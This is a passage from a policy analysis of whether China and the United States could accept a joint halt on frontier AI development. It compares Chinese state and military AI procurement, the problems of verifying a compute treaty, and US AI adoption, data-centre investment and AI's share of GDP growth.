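The larger problem is that some uses of AI never appear in public tenders. DeepSeek's weights are free, so a city that runs them on servers it already owns may not need a new contract. Shenzhen probably used an existing arrangement, since it installed R1 within three weeks of the model's release, a period that included the New Year holiday. Putuo allowed three weeks for bids alone. Police and state security agencies can also keep contracts secret, so the public record is likely to be thinnest for the uses that matter most to political control.

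Published notices also include systems that stand idle, a problem China has had with data centres. According to Thome, companies and local governments announced more than 500 data centres in about two years, and at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, but many stood unused. Conversely, if districts follow the October guidelines and share provincial systems, the number of tenders will fall even as more officials use AI, and a count of notices alone would wrongly show adoption declining.

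Usage records would settle much of this. The Cyberspace Administration of China and the NDRC told departments to keep logs and evaluate results, so the city probably knows how many tickets its AI writes and how often operators correct them. It could publish both figures without exposing anyone's complaint. Procurement records may at least become more reliable, since officials now have orders to use AI to check tender documents and detect bid rigging (Zhu, *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding*, 2026).

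### Would the Party refuse a halt to keep control?

The Communist Party has reason to want better AI because cameras record more than officers can watch and hotlines receive more complaints than analysts can study. Future AI agents might link a worker's unpaid wages, angry post and train ticket to Beijing, then alert an official before anyone protests. Shanghai already wants its hotline to deal with problems before residents complain about them. Leaders who see this potential might be reluctant to give it up, especially while slow growth adds to public grievances.

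But the Party controlled the country before large language models, and under a halt it would keep its cameras, databases, censors and current models. Officials could spend years linking these more closely, so surveillance could still expand. Unlike an army, the police mainly face Chinese citizens, whose AI tools would stop improving too. Social control therefore seems a fairly weak reason to refuse a halt that both countries follow.

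People who expect Beijing to accept a halt often add that its leaders fear uncontrolled AI. The government's record partly supports this. During the crackdown of 2020 to 2022, it fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and was willing to wreck the private tutoring industry, worth tens of billions of dollars, for ideological control. The internet regulator also wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, as Singer and Sheehan recount. In April 2023 it proposed requiring generative AI companies to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data and output, which was practically impossible.

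The regulator softened those rules by July, after scholars and companies objected. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a pattern in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind. In 2023 they had just learned from ChatGPT how far behind they were. Their wish to catch up outweighed their fear of uncontrolled AI, and it could do so again if a halt came while China was behind.

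The Party's fear was also mostly about information that could weaken it, which censorship and registration can control without a treaty. A halt would address a different danger, that people might lose control of AI systems. The Party's past crackdowns show that it will accept economic losses to protect its power, but not that it sees more capable AI as a threat to that power.

The security agencies could find inspection harder to accept than the loss of better models. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues requires inspection of systems with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. At the minimum specification, Putuo's 48 chips would equal about 14 H100s. If the hotline's 104 chips were similar, they would equal about 30, and American inspectors would have to confirm what they were being used for. Beijing's own policy of pooling government computing would push more systems over the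 limit. Even if inspectors never saw residents' complaints or police video, security officials would have to trust that they couldn't. The officials would probably ask for the lighter checks that the draft allows at sensitive military and intelligence sites, which would leave more chips in places where a secret training run would be harder to detect.

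## Military-civil fusion and the armed forces' use of AI

Lighter inspection of military computing would require both governments to agree on which computers are military. That is hard in China because the armed forces buy AI from universities and start-ups that also serve civilians, and want to run the same free models as factories and city offices. Chinese leaders encouraged much of this overlap, which makes cheating on a halt harder to rule out but also gives some evidence of how much the armed forces would lose from one.

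### How fusion grew

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged the state companies that armed the PLA to make civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make the arms industry more efficient. This was close to the reverse of military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping has since made a main part of his defence policy. Xi wants the armed forces to draw on civilian technology and civilian firms to compete for work that a few state companies used to share. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study of the PLA's AI suppliers by Georgetown's CSET, recounts this history. It adds that Beijing's goals have not changed, but it has used the term less often in recent years, for unclear reasons.

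In 2017 Xi set up a central commission to direct military-civil fusion, which he chairs. Universities and research institutes do much of the work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University has signed research agreements with the aircraft maker AVIC and the shipbuilder CSSC, and Tsinghua University has similar agreements with two missile and space groups. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, runs national key laboratories, builds robots for factories and underwater work, and has won four AI contracts from the PLA. A 2017 law on standards directs the state to use suitable civilian standards in defence and to turn suitable military ones into civilian ones, so that parts made for one market fit the other.

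Civilian firms have good reasons to bid for defence work. Registered military suppliers can get subsidies, and a small public contract may lead to invitation-only ones with higher profit margins than civilian sales.

### Who sells AI to the PLA

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 award notices for AI-related military contracts, published between January 2023 and December 2024. Their broad definition included data processing, virtual-reality training and hardware that might contain AI, but excluded medical equipment. They classified each notice separately by keyword and with an OpenAI language model, and a person resolved any disagreements.

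In all, 3,789 organisations bid and 1,560 won at least one contract. The 2,090 notices that listed a price add up to $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. The total is roughly a thousandth of China's military spending over the same two years.

The researchers then sorted the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts into three types, counting subsidiaries as part of their parent companies. One type, "nontraditional vendors", consists of firms that do not describe themselves as state-owned.

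| Supplier | Organisations | Contracts won | Total value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The values cover only contracts with a published price. The 410 is an estimate based on the state companies' average and the share of their notices that gave no price.

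The established arms industry still earns most of the contract money. The electronics group CETC won 90 contracts, more than any other state company, and research institutes inside the state companies earned over half of those companies' total. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts, and the "Seven Sons", a group of universities with close ties to the defence industry, won 114.

The nontraditional vendors are younger and smaller, and two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for speech processing and translation and one for a decision-support system. PIESAT sells satellite data analysis and combat simulations, and most of Chengdu JOUAV's contracts were for drones and related equipment. Some of these products have civilian uses. Defense One (2025) describes technology that helps commercial ships use sea robots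 to find fish and could also help militia boats coordinate a blockade.

Civilian universities also do plainly military work. Chin reported in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong won contracts for a maritime "kill web" (a network that links sensors to weapons), for tracking fast-moving targets, and for generating designs for underwater drones.

Procurement seems to be growing. The PLA published 1,249 of these notices between May and December 2024, up 20 per cent from 1,039 in the same months of 2023, although McFaul and colleagues put the rise at 16 per cent. The published value rose by 12.5 per cent. Some notices from early 2023 are missing, so only the May to December periods can be compared.

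### Does the policy work?

Those who think fusion is working can point to the TB-001, a combat drone that the Rocket Force has flown on surveillance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Its maker, Sichuan Tengden, was set up in 2016 and is one of the first suppliers outside the state sector known to have sold the PLA a complete weapon system. CSET also found in an earlier study of PLA contracts that fusion was helping the armed forces acquire off-the-shelf commercial technology.

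Sceptics can answer that small firms win small contracts. State companies still face little competition for major weapons, and new suppliers still face high barriers. Many of the new firms might also have appeared without fusion, because China's whole technology sector was growing quickly at the time. McFaul and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the policy caused the change.

Their data may also overstate competition. Nontraditional vendors won 61 per cent of the contracts they bid for, about the same rate as state companies, and the researchers take this as a sign that state companies face real rivals. But the notices name only the three best bids, and the comparison covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so it leaves out firms that kept bidding and losing. Among all the bidders, 59 per cent won nothing.

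The line between state and private firms is unclear as well. Tengden's founder had been a senior engineer at a state aircraft design institute, and two provincial governments invested in the firm. After iFlytek Digital formally separated from iFlytek, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, iFlytek executives were its ultimate owners. Tengden and iFlytek Digital count as nontraditional because they do not describe themselves as state-owned.

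The study shows fairly clearly that the PLA can buy commercial AI when it wants to, which matters more for a halt than whether military-civil fusion is the reason. Most of the suppliers would have little financial reason to oppose a halt, since drones, simulators and speech software do not depend on the next frontier model. Secret contracts, which the study cannot cover, could look different.

The biggest gap concerns language models. Only five of the 338 suppliers are headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. Open weights have since made contracts with such developers less necessary, because a military unit can download a model and buy only the servers.

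### DeepSeek, Qwen and American models

PLA notices involving Chinese AI models appear in a report by two US House committees, according to Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In October 2024 the PLA wanted to run GLM, a family of models from the Beijing developer Zhipu, on a military office network and adapt it there. In January 2026 it sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. In July it specified DeepSeek for a cyber range, a network for training personnel, to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

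The committees' Republican chairmen released the report with 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The chairmen had a reason to stress the military link, but others can check the notices. The committees' evidence on Zhipu is weaker. People associated with a military cyber intelligence unit visited the company's headquarters several times, but the committees had only "moderate confidence" that this showed a channel between the unit and the company. They could not say what the visitors discussed, and they identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

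Chinese military researchers have also used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This method, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities. Under a halt, the researchers could still learn from existing American models, but no stronger ones would follow.

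*China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET's Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The PLA was looking for software to support commanders' decisions, sharpen sensor signals and combine data from many sources. It also wanted systems to follow foreign news, identify the political views of foreign populations and manipulate its adversaries' perceptions, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

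The Decoder also reports that the researchers think Beijing is trying out the technology it has, often on short timelines, hoping that small gains will add up. An army that works this way does not need a breakthrough to carry on, but it could adopt a better model quickly if one appeared.

### Data, trust and chips

The PLA's newspaper regularly publishes items saying that AI may analyse data and propose options but that a commander must make the final decision. Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama University in Japan, counted 45 such items in 2018 and 153 in 2025, according to a summary of his War on the Rocks article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The increase could mean that the PLA distrusts AI more than it used to, or that it has more AI and therefore more reason to warn officers about it.

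Chinese military writers also worry a great deal about incomplete, distorted or falsified data. Lim thinks political purges make the problem worse, although the military press hardly mentions the connection. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff. By one estimate, only about a fifth of the PLA's key posts have permanent holders. Officers who fear punishment may exaggerate how ready their units are, and an AI system would then give commanders false figures that look objective.

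If he is right, honest reports from their units would help commanders more than a better model would. But leaders who distrust their officers may also want AI more. Some of the researchers who studied the PLA's requests think Beijing may see AI as a way to make up for an inexperienced officer corps.

The clearest evidence on chips comes from a US congressional commission, which reported in November 2026 that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips because Huawei and other Chinese makers still lagged behind, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. This would suggest that at least some military projects need more computing power than Chinese suppliers can easily provide. The commission exists to examine the security risks of trade with China, so it has little reason to understate those risks.

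### Why some weapons are easier to limit

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that some technologies make arms control much harder than others. Each side needs enough information to catch the other cheating, but inspections can also reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Two properties of a technology determine how hard this trade-off is.

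Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how it is developed, where and how it is deployed, and how quickly it could be converted to the other use. When the two uses look alike, governments need closer inspections. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which depends partly on how cheaply it spreads. If the technology is in use everywhere, inspectors who examine it will also learn a lot about everything around it.

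| | Few uses | Many uses across the armed forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects, e.g. long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects with limited inspections, e.g. warships and aircraft |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Modest prospects with close inspections, e.g. nuclear technology | "Dead zone", e.g. cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970 |

Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 weapon technologies, some of which changed category over time, giving 29 cases. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it and five are neutral. In the dead zone they found only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

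Long-range missiles became easier to limit as they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

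As satellites took on more military and commercial work, it became harder to tell a repair craft from a weapon. Three rounds of US–Soviet talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in the late 1970s. During the talks, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered civilian. The Reagan administration later said that inspections thorough enough to settle such questions could reveal too much about other US systems.

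Nuclear technology falls in between. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so governments agreed to close inspections. They could accept the inspections because nuclear sites are separate from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors would learn little about tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone. They expect any sign of military use to lie deep in a system's code, which they think governments will refuse to show because it could reveal too much about other systems. They suggest limiting how countries use such technology rather than who has it. The November 2026 understanding on human control of military decisions is a limit of that kind. Its weakness is that a violation may be discovered only after it has caused damage.

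Military-civil fusion would make a ban on military AI harder to verify. Inspectors could hardly tell from examining iFlytek Digital's speech software whether it would serve tourists or translate intercepted radio messages. East China Normal University won a contract for software that helps unmanned vehicles make sense of their surroundings, which delivery robots also need to do. Inspectors would have to judge the uses of thousands of such products, and they would see civilian trade secrets and military work in the same buildings.

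### Does the argument apply to training compute?

The upper limit on training compute in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would apply whether a model was for a navy or a bank, so inspectors wouldn't need to know its purpose. But they would need to distinguish training from running existing models.

Vaynman and Volpe's four tests give a mixed answer on whether inspectors could tell AI training from everyday use. Both can run on the same chips in the same buildings, but the pattern of use often differs, because a very large training run ties many chips together for weeks while a chatbot can answer its users from separate machines. An operator could switch quickly from one to the other, since that takes new software but no new factory. Telling them apart is still probably easier than telling civilian from military AI, provided inspectors are on site or have reliable monitoring equipment there.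 Each exception the treaty allows, such as one for medical AI, would again require inspectors to judge what a system is for.

Vaynman and Volpe's evidence doesn't settle whether such a limit could work. Their sample excludes components and means of production, such as microprocessors and manufacturing techniques, partly because countries gain little from jointly limiting them. A training cluster is also a means of production, but two governments that feared superintelligence would gain a great deal from limiting it. The closest case in the sample is nuclear material, which inspectors track from plant to plant. Governments could count chips in a similar way.

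The risk that inspections will expose secrets is harder to avoid. Unlike an isolated nuclear plant, a large data centre may serve a hospital, a car maker and a naval research institute in the same week. To show American inspectors that it was not training a forbidden model, its operator might have to reveal who its customers were and how much computing they used, and the United States would then learn which universities do the PLA's work and how busy they are. China could ask for lighter checks on sensitive sites, as the draft allows, but with 1,560 contract winners in two years it could describe hundreds of places as sensitive.

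If China kept 1,600 H100s, a hundred times the inspection threshold, at a lightly inspected military site, the chips would reach the treaty's upper compute limit in about a week, perhaps before the next inspection.

Older arms treaties limited inspections in ways that might work for AI. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspectors could go, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended inspections after a set period. For AI, the PLA could move its secret computing to a few declared sites with a low limit on the number of chips, while ordinary data centres accepted full inspection. Ending inspections early would be riskier than it was for missiles, since old chips could be used for training again. The arrangement would undo part of military-civil fusion, because the PLA could no longer use civilian clusters in secret. But it might restrict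 the PLA less than it seems to, if most of the PLA's AI needs little compute.

### Which military systems need better models?

A halt would do little to hold back many of the systems in the CSET data. Harbin Engineering University won a contract for a model that helps groups of underwater drones keep formation. Another supplier, the Institute of Automation in the Chinese Academy of Sciences, works on algorithms that detect unusual magnetic signals, which can reveal a submarine. Developers can train such models on their own recordings with modest compute, and drones need models small enough to run on board. The draft treaty does not restrict small training runs, so the PLA could keep improving its swarms and sensors during a halt. That should make a halt easier for Chinese generals to accept, though the halt would do little to slow an arms race in drones.

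Better general-purpose models would help more with open-ended work. Cyber operations are the clearest case, because a more capable model can find flaws in unfamiliar software and carry an attack through more steps. Research agents could speed up weapons design, and staff officers could use stronger models to compare plans or search large numbers of foreign documents. In decision support, combining radar tracks into one picture doesn't need a frontier model, but recommending actions based on incomplete reports might.

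Even in these areas, the PLA can make some use of a model that trails the best American one. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues for judging Chinese AI by what it can do as well as by how far behind it is. An attacker may not need the newest model to break into a poorly defended network. A halt would leave the PLA with these abilities but stop both its cyber units and American ones from getting stronger models.

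On the evidence from 2023 and 2024, military work that needs frontier models looks small. But that evidence predates the release of DeepSeek's R1, and the cyber range notice suggests that the picture may be changing. Several signs would show this kind of dependence growing:

- The PLA asks for abilities that no available model has, where it now names models that anyone can download.
- It buys or rents clusters large enough for training, or pays developers such as Zhipu to train models for it.
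- Cyber, planning and research agents take a larger share of its contracts, and drones and sensors a smaller one.
- Units replace their models within weeks of each new release. The servers that had to run both DeepSeek and Qwen may be an early sign, since they would make switching easier.
- In talks on a halt, Beijing asks for a military exemption to train new models and not only to run old ones.

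Researchers could check the first four by repeating the CSET study with newer notices. They would need to add search terms such as "DeepSeek" and "Qwen" to the original keywords, which already include "large model" and Huawei's PanGu. If cyber notices disappeared from the public record while the number of other notices kept growing, the PLA would more likely have started to classify them than lost interest.

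## The same measures for the United States

AI adds a few tenths of a percentage point to China's growth, and few of the PLA's published contracts needed a frontier model. It is easier to judge how much this matters by comparing China with the United States, which would also have to sign a halt. The United States has better statistics than China on who uses AI, but economists' estimates of AI's share of recent American growth range from almost nothing to nearly all of it.

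### How many American firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. In July 2026 about 22 per cent said they had. Large firms are much more likely to use it. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 33.5 per cent of those with 100 to 249 and between 21 and 24 per cent of those with fewer than 50.

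Unlike the Chinese ministries, the bureau publishes its question, specifies the period it covers and includes the smallest employers, but its series has a break. Until November 2025 it asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12 per cent of the largest said yes. It then asked about use in "any" business function, and by February 2026 about 30 per cent of them said yes. Few large firms can have started using AI in those months, so the new wording probably explains most of the increase. Because of an executive order, the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI since 19 October 2026. The new term covers the same everyday software, but some businesses may think it means something more advanced and answer no.

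Individual use looks much like China's. By August 2025, 55 per cent of people in the United States and 37 per cent of workers used generative AI (Rubinton and Patro, 2026, *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*, Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis). Individual use in China passed 50 per cent in the first half of 2026.

Private surveys give higher rates for firms, as they do in China. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put AI use among small businesses at 66 per cent, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). Goldman Sachs found 86 per cent use among owners who had attended its business programme, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). In both surveys, about 6 per cent reported that AI had reduced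 their staff. Most of the others presumably still employ people who could do the work without AI.

The Chamber also found that 78 per cent of users thought limits on access to AI would slow their growth. Owners would keep the models they have under a halt, so this finding is a weaker sign of reliance than it would be if a halt limited access.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, but executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years. Some of that gain may need better models, and some may only need more practice with existing ones. Adoption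 has advanced since the paper came out in early 2026.

### The money going into data centres

The two countries differ far more in investment than in use. Analysts expect Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to make capital investments of $892 billion in 2026 and $1,131 billion in 2027 (Slok, van Steenis and colleagues, 2026, *The macro implications of the AI investment boom*). A year earlier, the forecast for 2026 was $465 billion.

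If US GDP is about $32 trillion, the 2026 figure equals 2.8 per cent of it. China's AI capital spending, at 1.2 trillion yuan, is about 0.8 per cent of Chinese GDP. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the American companies also build abroad and buy things unrelated to AI, while the Chinese estimate includes power grids. Even if a third of the American spending were excluded, the American share would still be more than twice as large.

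Slok and colleagues estimate that the American AI build-out will average 1.9 per cent of GDP a year from 2022 to 2029, less than the railways of 1865 to 1890 (2.3 per cent) but more than the telecom boom around 2000 (1.1 per cent). The AI figure includes forecasts for several years. The analysts work for Apollo, an investment firm with a $40 billion deal to lease AI chips and servers to SpaceX, so they have a stake in the build-out.

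Even without a halt, this investment will probably add less to growth next year. World Journal reports that the consultancy Capital Economics expects the four largest spenders to double their spending to about $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027. Investment adds to growth only when it rises, and the yearly increase would shrink from about $400 billion to $200 billion. Local opposition to data centres and the Democratic gains in the midterm elections could also slow construction.

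### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtract imports, because the other items include foreign goods. If a company builds a data centre for $100 million, including $60 million for servers from Taiwan, investment rises by $100 million and imports rise by $60 million, so American GDP rises by $40 million.

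The US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board estimated that AI investment added 0.73 percentage points, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Net imports of computers and their parts had taken off 0.45 points.

- Before the subtraction, AI added 0.73 + 0.45 = 1.18 points, and 1.18 ÷ 2.1 is 56 per cent of growth.
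- After it, AI added 0.73 points, and 0.73 ÷ 2.1 is 35 per cent of growth.

Two economists using the same data for the quarter could therefore report different results, one that AI provided more than half of American growth and the other that it provided about a third.

| Estimate by | Period | Share before imports | Share after imports | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | 92 per cent | | Gizmodo |
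| MRB Partners | 2025 | About 40 per cent | 20–25 per cent | Ramesh |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | | "Basically zero" | Gizmodo |
| Federal Reserve Board economists | First quarter of 2026 | 56 per cent | 35 per cent | Axios |
| ING | Second quarter of 2026, against a year earlier | 50 per cent | | Knightley |
| Apollo | January to September 2026 | 65 per cent | | Apollo |

Imports explain much of the spread. Imported AI equipment is subtracted from GDP as an import but also added as investment or inventories, so the two entries cancel out. Analysts at Euler, a Russian firm, calculated that these imports took about 1.5 points off growth in the third quarter of 2026, and the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) wrongly concluded from this that AI investment is holding the economy back. Imports did surge, partly because companies stocked up before a tariff took effect on 4 December.

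Economists also disagree about what to count. Furman's 92 per cent covers all information-processing equipment and software, according to Gizmodo (2026), so it includes ordinary laptops as well as AI servers. Knightley, an economist at the Dutch bank ING, got 50 per cent for the second quarter of 2026 with a broad definition of technology investment and 44 per cent with a narrower one.

AI's share of growth also depends on total growth. One percentage point from AI is half of 2 per cent growth but less than a quarter of 4.3 per cent growth. In November the government reported third-quarter growth of 4.3 per cent, up from a first estimate of 3.4 per cent, according to Brown (2026), *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*. The 65 per cent figure in Apollo's *AI Spending Powers 65% of GDP Growth* predates that revision.

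Growth figures exclude inflation, which adds to the confusion. Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter after falling for decades, the economist Dean Baker writes in The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, so some of the extra spending went on higher prices rather than more machines. About a third of the November revision came from a smaller adjustment for inflation, according to Freedom Bunker's *Q3 GDP Revised Sharply Higher To 4.3%* (2026), a polemical market commentary that reproduces the official breakdown.

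None of these calculations account for what would have happened without the boom. Baker thinks data centres are taking construction workers from other projects, and building outside that sector has fallen since the start of 2025. If those workers would otherwise have built offices, AI's real contribution is smaller than the accounting estimates. But official figures may miss some of AI's contribution. Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2025 that AI had added about 0.3 points a year since 2022, of which measured GDP included only about 0.1, according to Fortune (2025).

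### Where the 20–40 per cent figure comes from

People who argue that the world must stop AI soon often say that AI provided 20 to 40 per cent of US growth in 2025. The most likely source is MRB Partners, an investment research firm, which found that AI spending contributed roughly 40 per cent of growth before adjusting for imports and 20 to 25 per cent afterwards (Ramesh, 2026). These figures match both ends of the range, but nothing confirms that the claim came from them.

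Rubinton and Patro's estimate of 39 per cent probably helped keep the upper end of the range in use. ColoradoBiz reports it as the share for the first nine months of 2025, while Gizmodo reports it for the third quarter alone.

If MRB Partners is the source, the two ends of the range measure the same spending in different ways, and only the lower end describes American output. An advocate who quotes "up to 40 per cent" is therefore including the output of factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

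The same two methods give higher figures for 2026, at roughly 50 to 65 per cent before subtracting imports and 35 per cent after, though the second figure covers only the first quarter. Capital Economics expects much less, with AI investment adding about 0.3 percentage points in 2026, the same as in 2025. That would be about a tenth of average growth over the first three quarters, which was 2.9 per cent. A fair range for AI investment's share of American growth in 2026 is a tenth to a third, compared with less than a tenth in China on most estimates.

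A halt need not remove all of this at once. Capital Economics calculates that if AI spending fell by 10 per cent a year, growth would be only about 0.1 percentage points lower. At that ratio, halving the spending would lower growth by about half a percentage point.

### Share prices and household spending

Capital Economics expects the largest drag from an AI slowdown to come from consumers. Seven technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main American share index, in early 2026. Many Americans hold that index through pension plans, although the richest tenth of households own most of the shares.

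Those households are also doing much of the spending. Consumption rose at an annual rate of 4.2 per cent in the third quarter, driven mostly by higher-income households made wealthier by the stock market, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026). Wages could hardly have paid for that, since Baker estimates that total wages rose 0.6 per cent after inflation over the past year.

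Economists often assume that people spend about 3 cents less a year for each dollar of wealth they lose. If a halt reduced the value of household shares by $10 trillion, to take an illustrative figure, spending would fall by about $300 billion a year, or 0.9 per cent of GDP. That is nearly double the cost of halving AI investment. The Americans with most to lose from a halt therefore include people who have never worked in AI.

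The worldwide fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 was a small test of the estimate of 3 cents. Inflation-adjusted consumer spending stalled in October while the saving rate rose from 3.6 to 4.1 per cent, Brown reports. Inflation was also rising, so a single month is weak evidence. If spending keeps slowing as AI shares fall, the estimate will look about right.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and their customers

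Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November. Its revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI may be about as large. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, reported in September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion.

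These accounts are the best American evidence on whether firms keep paying for AI without official encouragement. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. They include more than half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as the year before. Some may be running large experiments that they will later drop, but few companies increase spending on an experiment ninefold unless it is useful.

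A halt would let those customers carry on. The danger to Anthropic is its commitment to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic can pay only if its sales keep growing very fast. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that growth has already slowed, and the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter. Under a halt, Anthropic would save the cost of training new models and might even make a profit, but it would probably have to renegotiate its contracts. Amazon and Google, two of its suppliers, would then lose orders on which they have based part of their building plans.

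Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion before the sale, around 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. A buyer who pays that price is betting on much higher revenue, and perhaps on much better models. Many ordinary savers now own a small stake in the company through their funds.

The American government buys from these companies directly. In mid-2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the agency that buys for civilian departments arranged access to ChatGPT and Claude for $1. The four contracts' combined maximum exceeds the total published value of the PLA contracts that McFaul and colleagues collected, but the Defense Department may spend less than the maximum, and both armed forces also buy in secret.

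### The two countries side by side

| Measure | China | United States | Can they be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI | Over 30 per cent of larger manufacturers, 2026 | 22 per cent of employers in July 2026; 40.7 per cent of those with 250 or more staff in October | Not comparable: different firms, and MIIT doesn't define use |
| People using generative AI | Over 50 per cent, mid-2026 | 55 per cent, August 2025 | Roughly comparable |
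| New industrial robots, 2024 | About 295,000 | About 34,200 | Comparable, but most robots need no frontier AI |
| Capital spending, 2026 | About $180 billion, 0.8 per cent of GDP | $892 billion, 2.8 per cent of GDP | Roughly comparable |
| AI's contribution to growth, 2026 | 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points | 0.3 points for the year; 0.73 in the first quarter | Roughly comparable |
| Sales of AI models | About $12 billion for the whole industry, 2025 | $33 billion for Anthropic alone, January to September 2026 | Not comparable: sales multiply within a year |
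| Household exposure to AI shares | Low, with most savings in housing | High, with seven technology firms a third of the main index | Not comparable in numbers, but the direction is clear |
| National adoption target | 70 per cent by 2027, 90 per cent by 2030 | No equivalent percentage | Comparable |
| Military AI contracts | $535.5 million in published prices, 2023–24 | Ceilings of $800 million for four firms, 2025 | Not comparable |

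One might expect American exposure to lie in investment, share prices and frontier companies, and Chinese exposure in state plans and wide industrial use. The figures support the American half well. The United States invests more than three times as large a share of its GDP in AI as China does, and its consumers depend on the share prices of the companies making those investments.

These measures support only part of the claim about China. Beijing sets adoption targets, holds officials responsible for meeting them and offers subsidies, while Washington has set no adoption target. But the evidence doesn't show that Chinese industry uses AI more widely than American industry. Only about one in ten large Chinese manufacturers uses large models, while four in ten large American firms across all industries had used some form of AI in the previous two weeks. The robot figures do show that China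 is automating its factories much faster, but those robots would keep working during a halt.

The United States spends about five times as much on AI as China does, but AI may add only a little more to US growth than to China's, because so many of the chips and servers come from abroad. Taiwan, South Korea, China and other suppliers would therefore bear part of the American loss from a halt. American leaders would still face a larger shock than Chinese leaders would on the first day, when share prices fell.

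MIIT could settle the industrial question at little expense by borrowing the Census Bureau's method. If it asked larger manufacturers whether they had used AI in the past two weeks, and the Census Bureau published its rate for manufacturers of the same size, the first row of the table could be comparable within months.

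## Whether Beijing could and would stop

China's smaller economic exposure to a halt matters only if the Chinese government can make its companies comply and wants to. Its record of closing industries gives a fair idea of what it can enforce. It is harder to tell whether the government wants a joint halt, because no senior Chinese official appears to have publicly accepted or rejected one.

### Industries that Beijing has closed or cut

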